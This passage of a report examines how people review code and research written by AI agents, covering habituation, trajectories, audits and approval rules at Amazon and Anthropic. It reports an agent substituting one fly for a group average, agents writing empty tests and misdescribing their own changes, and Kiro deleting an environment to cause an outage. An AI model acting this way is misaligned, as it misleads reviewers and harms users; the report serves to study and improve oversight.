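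*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same 400 people, examined the wording of 10,104 of their comments and found no significant decline in how specific or actionable the comments were. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The original study had reported that the number of words per review fell from 18.6 to 13.5, but the fall in the number of comments can explain nearly all of that. So reviewers wrote the same kind of comment less often. They may have read some changes properly and approved others without doing so, or read everything and found less to object to.

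The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests waited longer in a queue and then got a shorter look. This is plausible, but they measured only the total time, which would also have risen if people had read more slowly.

### Who counts as a reviewer

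Over a longer period, human review of agents' code in public projects seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests from 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about the same level as for human-written changes, which stayed near 14 per cent. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from around 20 minutes to two or three hours.

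Review coverage could be improving even as reviewers become habituated, although Agarwal and colleagues describe the two trends as opposites. Coverage is about whether anybody reviews a change, and habituation is about how readily the reviewer approves it. If a project begins to require an approval for every agent-written change, more changes will get a review, but many of the new reviews may be quick. The habituation data also ends in July 2025, before most of the improvement in coverage.

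The experience of the company that doubled its output is also consistent with the trend in public projects. The company started with human review of nearly everything and ran short of reviewers, whereas many public projects started by merging agents' changes without reading them. Both may be moving toward a similar practice.

Deciding whose review counts is harder. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests in an average project over the whole period.

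| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The shares with no human review are higher than 14 per cent because every project counts equally here, however few changes it merges, and because the figures for agents include the early months.)

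The same data can show that agents' code gets less independent review than people's code, or more, depending on whether the agent counts as a tool or as the author. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, comments on the result and merges it. If the agent is a tool, like a text editor, the developer is the author and nobody independent has reviewed the change. Adding the last two rows shows that, on this count, independent people reviewed 25.4 per cent of agent-written changes and 48.0 per cent of human-written ones. If the agent is the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share for agent-written changes rises to 65.5 per cent, which is higher than the share for human-written ones.

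I think whether a developer can review code they asked an agent to write depends on the kind of fault. Because the developer didn't write the code, they can notice a calculation that gives the wrong result. But if they misunderstood what the company needed, they will probably approve code that does the wrong thing. A developer who asked for a faster report may also know no more than the agent about what is in the storage folder, and wants the report finished. For faults like these, the developer is much closer to an author, and the team still needs someone else to review the code.

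Counting the developer as a reviewer also assumes that they checked the code, which a comment doesn't prove. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classifies the comments people left on pull requests in repositories that had both agent-written and human-written ones. Instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, made up 26 per cent of human comments on agent-written changes, compared with fewer than 2 per cent on human-written changes. A developer can see that a test failed and tell an agent to fix it without opening the code.

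The same study shows how much the choice of projects matters. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, however, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1 per cent of the agent-written ones and 30.8 per cent of the human-written ones. Projects with little visible review of agents' work may therefore have little visible review of any work.

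### What reviewers say has changed

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had unusually heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. In the survey, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22 per cent said it had become easier.

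Thirty-five per cent of reviewers said that at least half the time, their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. This had become more common for 47 per cent and less common for 19 per cent. Forty-one per cent felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Unlike complacent reviewers, who trust the agent and feel comfortable approving its work, these reviewers were uneasy and approved it anyway. Both may miss the same faults, but warning these reviewers that agents make mistakes would do little to help, because they already believe it and have run out of time.

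Nearly half of those who answered said that when they relied on AI reviewers, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Most respondents thought that AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because people turn to AI when they have too much to review.

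Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change partly from the author's seniority and record, which made sense when good engineers wrote their own code. Now a senior engineer may submit a change that he or she has barely read. One interviewee said that every pull request needs the scrutiny one would give to an intern's. In the survey, 49 per cent said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain a change, and 26 per cent said less common. A junior reviewer therefore has less reason than before to defer to a senior author. But reviewers with twice as many changes to read don't have time to examine each one that closely.

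Teams may also be losing some shared awareness before a review begins. Forty-four per cent of respondents agreed that authors discuss designs with them less in advance, and 20 per cent disagreed. Without that discussion, a reviewer may not learn what a colleague was trying to do until they read a finished change of several hundred lines. Sixty-two per cent agreed that reviews felt less like mentoring, one of the ways juniors learn what to look for, and 19 per cent disagreed. Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code as a whole.

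However, 47 per cent of survey respondents said that pull request descriptions now included the necessary context more often, while 20 per cent said less often. The interviewees were more negative than the survey respondents on several points, probably because they did more reviewing. Only about 9 per cent of the people invited to the survey gave usable answers, and those who were struggling may have been keener to reply.

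### What a silent approval means

An approval without comments looks the same in the log whether the reviewer trusted the agent and didn't look, had too little time to look properly, sensibly saved their effort for a riskier change, or read every line and had nothing to say.

Much of the silent approval that looks like a response to AI agents was also normal practice long before them. At the company that doubled its output, people already approved half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote many of them. Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share approved without comment rose considerably, from about 56 to 69 per cent.

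Some evidence suggests that reviewers triage, giving more attention to riskier changes. Agarwal and colleagues studied public projects, including some that sometimes merged changes without review. In those projects, nobody reviewed 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests, compared with 41 per cent of their changes that reorganised existing code and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the figures ranged only from 8 to 14 per cent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, half of the 203 respondents required additional human review for high-risk changes. Only 7 per cent reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other pull requests.

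However, triage works only if people can tell which changes are risky. A change to a test can be risky, though it looks harmless because it doesn't alter the product. Some of the people Newman and colleagues interviewed said that agents can write tests that check nothing, and a team that merges such a test unread will later treat its result as proof that other changes are safe. The pull request in the running example also looked routine, because it was meant to speed up a report.

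Some checking also goes unrecorded, although nobody knows how much. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents said they were being more selective about which comments to leave. A reviewer who notices a badly named variable but doesn't mention it has read the code without leaving a record. People also discuss changes in meetings and chats that the review log doesn't cover. Duma and colleagues therefore warn that a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody oversaw the change, although their method has to count a pull request without comments as unreviewed.

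It would help a little if review software also logged which files a person opened and for how long. A 400-line change approved after six seconds almost certainly went unread. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker to record how long and how thoroughly 32 participants read code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. But as with the simulated mammograms, time spent looking doesn't prove that a reviewer understood the code.

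Another method is to have someone thoroughly examine a random sample of the silently approved changes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are unsafe and a team silently approves 500. If the team chooses those 500 no better than at random, they will include about 25 unsafe changes, and an audit of 200 of them should find about 10. If the reviewers are good at picking out safe changes and let only five unsafe ones through, the audit should find about two. A low number would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewers had read the changes or had correctly judged that they didn't need to.

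A company could tell these explanations apart by planting faults in a copy of the code that customers never use, some in changes that look risky and others in changes that look routine. Reviewers who read everything carefully should catch many of both. Those who triage should catch the faults in risky-looking changes and miss those in routine-looking ones. Reviewers who have stopped checking, whether because they trust the agents or because they lack time, will miss both.

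To find out whether reviewers miss faults because they trust the agents or because they lack time, the company could halve the workload of some randomly chosen reviewers for a month. If they catch more of the planted faults, the company needs more reviewers or fewer changes. If they don't, extra time won't help, and individual feedback on the faults they missed might work better.

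## What reviewers are told about how an agent worked

A review log shows who approved a change, but not what they knew about how the agent made it. An agent can reach the same result by a sound procedure or by a lucky shortcut. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes how this happened in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks and judge whether the agents do them in a way that scientists would accept.

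Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components. Knowledge means understanding what an agent can do and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret its steps as well as its output. Control means being able to limit what it does, for example by restricting which files it can open. Intervention means stepping in early enough to stop or correct it. Intervention depends on the other three, because a person with a pause button still has to know when to press it. Passi and Singh think the companies building agents concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

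People can oversee an agent before it starts by giving it instructions and limits (steering), while it works (real-time monitoring), or after it finishes (post-hoc auditing). The laboratory provided an example of each.

### A correct answer from one fly

In the auditing example, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the team's tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they read its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so somebody had to read the steps to find the shortcut. With a less typical fly, the figures would have been wrong and the tolerance check would probably have caught it.

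Passi and Singh describe a quick monitoring check by Ryo, the lead researcher, on an agent that had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo looks at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling began. But the plot can still look plausible after another error Ryo described. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. Because the team doesn't watch its agents continuously, the example shows only what would be worth watching for, not someone stopping a failure in progress.

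The steering example was a debate about how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution", so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. Reviewers also need to see the prompt to know whether the agent ignored an instruction when it didn't average each fly separately, or filled a gap that a person had left.

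In each case, somebody knew something that the output file didn't contain. The scientists knew the rule about averaging, but the tolerance check didn't test for it. Ryo knew what a walking fly's legs should look like and which counting error to suspect. Rachel raised her concern in a team meeting, and Ryo explained his plot in conversation, pointing at the screen. Sharing knowledge by talking works in a small group that shares a method. A colleague who received only the file would have seen a tidy and correct result. A few episodes from one laboratory can't show how often agents take such shortcuts, but they show that checking the answer isn't always enough.

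### Reading the record of an agent's steps

One solution is to give reviewers the agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, commands and results, but it can be too long to read quickly. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that was asked which two presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

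*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people who read long lists of an agent's actions overlooked errors in them. Summarising several steps at once left less to read but could hide errors. A new interface made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong.

A better layout can at least save time. In a controlled study for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what coding agents had done and where they had gone wrong. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with a visual display and 99.7 seconds with an ordinary log. However, participants knew from each question what to look for, which a reviewer usually has to work out alone.

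*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of how an agent worked helps reviewers find faults in its code. The reviewers were AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results are only a rough guide to how people would do. Three coding agents each attempted the same 113 programming tasks, producing 339 pieces of code. A language model compared each piece with a reference solution that the reviewers couldn't see, and wrote 882 comments on the problems it found. In an earlier test on 100 pull requests, the same procedure recovered about 81 per cent of the human reviewers' comments.

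The AI reviewers found 23.0 per cent of the known problems when they had only the finished change and the surrounding code. Access to the full record of the agent's work raised this to 25.9 per cent, but it helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the record's text. More selective ways of using the record worked better.

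| What the AI reviewer used besides the code | Known problems found | Problems behind a failed task found | Median minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% | 1.9–2.4 |
| Written messages, without commands or results | 29.0% | 30.8% | 1.9–2.9 |
| Evidence it picked from the record before reading the code | 27.8% | 31.7% | 2.2–3.4 |
| The record, but only after reading the code | 27.1% | 32.5% | 2.6–4.1 |
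| A list of questions, each linked to a step in the record | 30.4% | 40.4% | 3.2–7.1 |

In one review, a message in the record of the agent's work was wrong but still helped the reviewer decide what to test. The agent was adding a feature to a program that converts data from one form to another. Users can supply their own conversion rules, and the agent wrote that the new feature would still follow them. The reviewer tested this with a rule that always returned 999. The old code returned 999, but the new feature returned 1.

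The list of questions worked best but cost between $1.13 and $2.06 per review, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the finished change alone. Its largest advantage was in finding problems that caused tasks to fail, but there were only 51 of these. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were mistaken, but reviewers with the list made 1,994 comments in total and those with only the finished change made 1,945, so the list didn't help simply by making them comment more. Even with the list, reviewers missed about 70 per cent of the known problems.

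The minutes in the table are machine time. Nobody measured how long a person would need to read the same material. A short list of questions might save more time for people than for software, which reads thousands of words in seconds.

### Who can vouch for a claim

A record can show that an agent ran a test, but a reviewer still has to decide whether it was the right test and whether anyone understood the result. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this a problem of "evidence ownership" in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. For example, a reviewer who reads in a pull request that the figures in a report haven't changed can't tell from that statement whether the developer compared the old and new figures or the agent wrote it without anybody checking.

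The researchers surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, who answered matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. Of these, 64.9 per cent had less initial trust in AI-written changes and 61.1 per cent wanted more evidence before approving them. When asked what most often convinces them to approve a human-written change, 41.0 per cent chose tests of the risky behaviour and 28.5 per cent chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, 23.8 per cent chose tests and 55.2 per cent chose their own reasoning.

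Respondents were more likely to run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65.0 per cent) than for human-written ones (52.1 per cent), but less willing to treat those tests as sufficient. This is reasonable, because an agent that misunderstands a task may write a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

If ownership were unclear, 29.3 per cent of respondents would pause their review of an AI-written change, twice the 14.6 per cent who would do so for a human-written one. If they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-written change and 19.4 per cent would block a human-written one.

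Reviewers seem to want assurance that somebody understands an AI-written change more than they want a named owner for it. 33.9 per cent wanted somebody to state that they could explain and maintain an AI-written change, compared with 16.3 per cent for a human-written one. About 13 per cent chose a named maintenance owner as one of the most useful things to receive, whether a person or an AI had written the code. Reviewers also seem to doubt that the person who prompted the agent can answer questions. When checking difficult logic, 70.9 per cent would ask the author of a human-written change for clarification, but 50.0 per cent would ask the person who prompted an AI-written one.

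These answers are self-reported, and people may be less strict when busy. Respondents also compared the two kinds of change side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, another paper from the same survey, reports that 64.9 per cent said a vague or generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. But an agent can easily write a more specific description without anybody having checked more of its claims.

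### Testing whether people understand what they merged

Somebody may sincerely say "I can explain this change" and be wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that an independent auditor choose a piece of work at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, somewhat like the oral examination for a doctorate. Those people could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Each important aspect of the work would need at least one person who understood it, and the auditor would look for understanding that existed when the company approved the work. If the team failed the audit, the company would have to pause releases that depend on the work until the team could show that they understood it.

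Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional audit of software that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result. People had reviewed every pull request, and all the automated tests had passed. The team leader describes the design well and says that the software leaves out experiments that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished experiment could be promoted. The team fails the audit. In a second fictional case, an engineer can't explain a strange result and hasn't handled it very well, but knows exactly what remains uncertain. That team passes because the audit tests understanding, not the quality of the research.

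Under the proposal, a team can pass an audit even if its members didn't share what they knew before approving a change. Suppose an auditor asks about the change that requested access to the storage folder. The junior engineer can explain that the report never reads from the folder, and the senior engineer can explain everything else. Together they can answer every question about the code, even though the senior engineer approved the change without knowing what the junior engineer knew. The auditor should therefore also ask what the approver knew at the time.

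Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Their proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 52 hours per audit. This may be worthwhile for a system that trains powerful AI models, but not for most pull requests. An ordinary software team could try something much quicker, such as picking one merged change a month and asking the person who approved it to spend ten minutes explaining it.

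The data that accompany the proposal concern reviewers' attention, not their understanding. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

Reviewers didn't necessarily write fewer comments. The median regular contributor submitted about 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so the same number of comments would have meant a rate per line of about 35 per cent of its earlier level. This rough calculation fits the pattern at the company that doubled its output. Only something like an audit could show whether understanding has declined too.

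### A handover note for an agent's change

Audits happen after the work, but a short note could help reviewers before they approve it. Rahman and colleagues recommend that people who submit AI-written changes say which parts they revised, which claims they checked themselves, what evidence they have and what remains open. The note below follows that advice and adds the agent's original goal and any disagreement. It is an invented example for the pull request in which an agent sped up a slow report and asked for access to a storage folder.

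| Part of the note | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Goal given | "Make the monthly sales report load in under five seconds without changing its figures." |
| Steps taken | The agent rewrote two database queries. It also tried to save results in a storage folder and requested permission to read it. It abandoned that plan, but the permission request is still in the change. |
| Checks run | All 212 automated tests passed. The report loaded in 3.8 seconds on average over ten attempts. No test covers permissions. |
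| Who verified which claim | Figures unchanged: the developer compared three months of old and new reports. Faster loading: automated timing only. Permission needed: the agent says so, but nobody has checked. |
| What remains unchecked | What the folder contains now, and who else uses it. |
| Dissent | The junior engineer wants to remove the permission because the final code never opens the folder. The senior engineer believes the folder holds only test data but hasn't looked. |

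The note records the junior engineer's doubt where others will see it, and it includes a question that the security specialist could answer in seconds. It also shows that the senior engineer's confidence about the folder is based on memory.

An agent could draft the first three entries from its record, with links so reviewers can check them. People should write the other three, because the agent can't vouch for a claim for someone else. They should also say what they did, such as "compared three months of reports", rather than just "verified". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* suggests that highly visible green ticks may have contributed to users' misplaced confidence, since the interface could also show them beside requirements it had wrongly confirmed.

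Writing such a note for every change would take too long, and Rahman and colleagues think routine changes need only a brief summary. But this pull request looked routine, so a team could require the full note whenever a change touches permissions, customer data or security, however small it is. A second reviewer could read the goal and the steps first, and see who had checked what only after recording a verdict, though no experiment has tested this format.

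### When every reviewer reads the same summary

Many teams will be tempted to let the agent write the whole note. Reviewers are likely to rely on the note because few have time to read the full record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper about agents' summaries of their own work, cites interviews in which seventeen developers said they oversaw agents mostly through spot checks and rules of thumb.

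An agent's account of its work can be wrong. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents describe their changes without human oversight, so they could mislead reviewers on a large scale.

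A single summary is especially risky for a team because an omission affects every reviewer. Suppose a summary omits one in four dangerous permissions. Each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the permissions it mentions and 80 per cent of those it omits, or 35 per cent overall. If three reviewers' misses were independent, all three would miss about 4 per cent of dangerous permissions. Because they read the same summary, all three miss about 13 per cent. Adding three more reviewers who read it reduces this only to about 7 per cent, whereas six independent reviewers would all miss about 0.2 per cent. The team would gain more from a better summary, or from one reviewer who doesn't read the summary.

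A second summary from another AI may help less than expected. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, when AI reviewers running on GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the finished change, they found about 16 per cent of the known problems in code written by the same model, compared with 24 to 28 per cent in the other agents' code. The reviewers may have tended to miss the same problems as the coding agent. But GPT-5.6 Sol's code also had only about half as many known problems as the other agents' code, and those that remained may have been harder to find.

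Withholding the agent's account from everybody would be a mistake too, because reviewers who read its messages found more problems than those who saw only the code. A team could instead give the account to one reviewer and only the original goal and the code to another. Results from Luo and colleagues give this some support. Their two review tools each examined the code with the 882 known problems, which gave 1,764 chances to find one. Reviewers with the list of questions found 574, and reviewers with only the finished change found 428. Together they found 714, including 140 that those with the list had missed. Any second attempt would probably have produced some of that gain, so the experiment doesn't show that two reviewers with different information do better than two with the same list.

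## Approval rules at Amazon, at Anthropic and in EU law

A handover note only helps if somebody has to read it before the change takes effect, and the rules for who that is vary. Newspapers reported that Amazon had a policy based on the rank of the change's author, which Amazon denied. The Anthropic team that develops the coding agent Claude Code bases its rule on how risky a change looks. The European Union's AI Act will require two people for one kind of decision in some uses of face recognition.

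### What Amazon said it changed

In early March 2026 an outage on Amazon's shopping site and app left some customers unable to check out or see prices. On 10 March Amazon's retail technology staff discussed recent outages at their weekly meeting. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, had emailed staff about adding safeguards. According to Rogelberg's (2026) summary of the report in *‘Proceed with caution’*, one safeguard would require junior and mid-level engineers to get more senior ones to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

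Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the newspaper had also seen two versions of a document for the meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted those words before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

In its reply, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

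Both accounts could be largely true. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or narrowed, and the extra friction for critical systems may apply regardless of who wrote a change or how. The deletion could mean that Amazon was hiding a cause, or that somebody removed a claim the evidence didn't support. A senior manager reportedly planned the rule, but the public record doesn't show that Amazon adopted it.

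Amazon had announced a different review requirement after an earlier incident. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system at the company's cloud division, AWS. According to the Financial Times, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the problem affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one region. The technology news site GeekWire reports that the company then introduced safeguards including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use.

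This doesn't contradict the denial in March. The December requirement covered access to AWS systems, called for review by a peer rather than a senior engineer, and apparently applied whether or not an engineer used AI. It addresses the Kiro incident better than senior sign-off on code would. A colleague who reviews a role before an agent gets it can see that it allows deletion, but sign-off on code could miss the deletion itself, because an agent that already has the role may act without opening a pull request.

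Senior sign-off might not have prevented the wiki incident either, and correcting the wiki would have taken less work. An engineer who asks an AI tool a question and then makes the change by hand may not think of the change as AI-assisted. Even if a senior engineer had reviewed it, the review would have helped only if the reviewer knew that the wiki was out of date, which the code might not have revealed.

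### Senior sign-off as a design

Senior sign-off still has advantages. Senior staff are more likely to know which documents are out of date and which systems depend on each other. When an AI's suggestion about a mammogram was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the right answer more than twice as often as the least experienced. The rule also designates someone who must approve the work, which the two law firms in the Lacey case never did for their citations.

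The most obvious drawback is delay. Suppose a senior can sign off 20 changes in an eight-hour day, and that changes arrive at random and vary a lot in how long they take to review. By the standard formula for such a queue, the average time from submission to sign-off is 1/(20 − n) working days, where n is the number of changes submitted per day. That is 48 minutes at 10 changes a day and a full working day at 19, so a team that nearly doubles its output with AI waits ten times as long. At 20 or more changes a day, the backlog grows without limit.

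Real teams can move work between reviewers, so they don't follow this formula exactly. But Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review on its internal projects was often hours. Allowing only seniors to approve changes would leave fewer people to share the work. Overloaded seniors can also shorten the queue by approving changes they haven't read, as reviewers with too many pull requests already seem to do.

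Juniors may also check less because a senior will look afterwards. Let j be the share of faults a junior misses when nobody else will check, and k the share they miss when they expect a senior to check. Let s be the share of those remaining faults that the senior misses too. The rule catches more faults only if:

k·s < j

Suppose the junior misses 30 per cent of faults when working alone, but 60 per cent when a senior reviews the work afterwards. A careful senior who catches 80 per cent of the remaining faults reduces the total missed to 12 per cent. A senior who reads only half of the changes with the same care catches 40 per cent of the remaining faults, so 36 per cent of all faults get through, more than the 30 per cent the junior would have missed alone.

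The assumption that a junior misses twice as many faults is pessimistic, because first inspectors in the laboratory didn't relax, unlike the students who monitored a controller simultaneously. If juniors don't relax at all, even a careless senior adds some safety, though perhaps not enough to justify the wait.

Another weakness of a rule based on rank is that it exempts senior staff. In Johnson v. Dunn, a partner added the invented citations, and because of his position nobody checked them. If only AI-assisted changes have to wait for approval, engineers also have a reason not to mention that they used AI.

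A company could avoid some of these problems by requiring a second person to approve all changes to permissions or payments, including those made by seniors. It could also tell each junior privately which faults the senior found in their work. Individual feedback restored the missing checks in the Berlin experiments, and it would also help juniors learn. Juniors would still find it hard to object after a senior has approved, so they should record any doubts before the senior approves the work.

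### How a change reaches users of Claude Code

The Claude Code team, which uses Claude to write about 90 per cent of its code, chooses reviewers based on how risky a change is. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) say the team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents. They think it is better to ask what could go wrong and which check would catch it than to ask whether a human read the code.

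Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced it. Once the pull request is open, another set of automated tests must pass before anyone can merge it. Agents also look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate AI review covers security problems.

@IT's Japanese summary of the post, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, adds that the bug reviewer posts a finding only if enough agents agree with it, and leaves out purely stylistic comments. Each posted finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes the problem or explains why it can stay.

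A classifier, a program that sorts changes into categories, then decides how many people must approve.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind an off switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

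A second classifier can flag a change for review by another person even when the first requires no reviewer. After approval, the tests run again on the latest version of the code, because two changes that work separately can fail together. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, then to the public in stages, and the team can switch many of them off without releasing new software. The change's author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for problems.

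The process depends heavily on the classifiers, since a dangerous change that both label harmless may reach users without a person reading it. Auditing a random sample of changes labeled low-risk would show how often this happens. The team does not yet have a way to tighten approval rules automatically when reverts or incidents rise, and @IT reports that the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's approval.

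Requiring a person to approve more changes wouldn't necessarily make those changes much safer. *Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the software vendor Unless, cites Anthropic figures showing that users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests and that human review caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Anthropic published these figures when it made a more automatic mode the default, so they support a decision it had already made. They also concern single commands, which people may approve more casually than a whole pull request.

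### When the same model writes and reviews

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer and blogger paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may all miss the same things. Voting doesn't solve this, because the agents vote only on bugs that one of them has already reported.

Suppose that Claude can't recognise 10 per cent of faults, and each agent independently finds 60 per cent of the rest. Five agents will together find 89 per cent of all faults, and no number of agents will find more than 90 per cent. A different reviewer who finds half of what the five agents missed will raise the total to almost 95 per cent.

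In paddo's own projects, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these found a serious bug. One bug would have let a user read another user's files. A second review by Claude might also have found more bugs, but paddo did not compare the two. Twelve of the 29 came from one large pull request, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and Claude itself judged which findings were real.

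A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of a shared blind spot. On one programming task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. Using a different model only partly solves the problem, because about a quarter of the other models' findings in paddo's reviews were wrong, and somebody or something has to separate those from the correct ones.

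### Context on request, and ownership of the merge

Code review has also helped engineers learn about one another's work. According to @IT, nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the product, and the team thinks nobody needs one. An engineer who wants to understand part of the code asks Claude, which explains the current code in a few minutes. Most members also work in open channels, where colleagues can see and comment on what they are building.

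This is close to the distributed view of awareness, and it works well for someone with a question. The junior engineer in the running example could ask what the new permission gives access to. But the senior engineer, who already believes the folder holds test data, has no reason to ask. An explanation based only on the code would leave out the customer passwords that somebody moved into the folder last week. If Claude misunderstood the task when it wrote the change, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding.

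The team's rule for responsibility is "You land it, you own it", where "land" means merge. Someone who merges a small or medium-sized change usually has to fix it if it breaks. Incident reviews focus on which layer should have caught the problem rather than on who is to blame, which should make people more willing to admit what they didn't check.

Making authors responsible for the merge gives them a reason to be careful, since they will have to deal with the consequences. But it makes it clearer who must repair a change than who must check it. An author can merge a change without reading it and, if it fails, ask Claude to fix it. The incentive is also weak for a security hole that stays hidden for a year, because the author may have left by then.

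### What Anthropic's figures show

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. Suppose the team had previously reverted 5 of 100 merged changes. With exactly twice as many merges and a revert rate exactly 40 per cent lower, it would revert 6 of 200. Users would face slightly more broken changes in total, but the team would have merged twice as many changes.

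That is a good result, but it can't show which layer produced it. Claude may have improved over the summer, or the average change may have become simpler. A revert rate also misses hidden faults, as it did at the company that doubled its output. People on this team can turn a feature off or release a correction instead of reverting, so the rate could have fallen because they did so more often. The team also monitors incidents, which should reveal some of these cases.

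In one pull request, agents reviewed and fixed the code more than 50 times overnight. @IT reports that about 59 per cent of the code the AI reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding old bugs a few at a time. After the team changed the rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65 to 78 per cent, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

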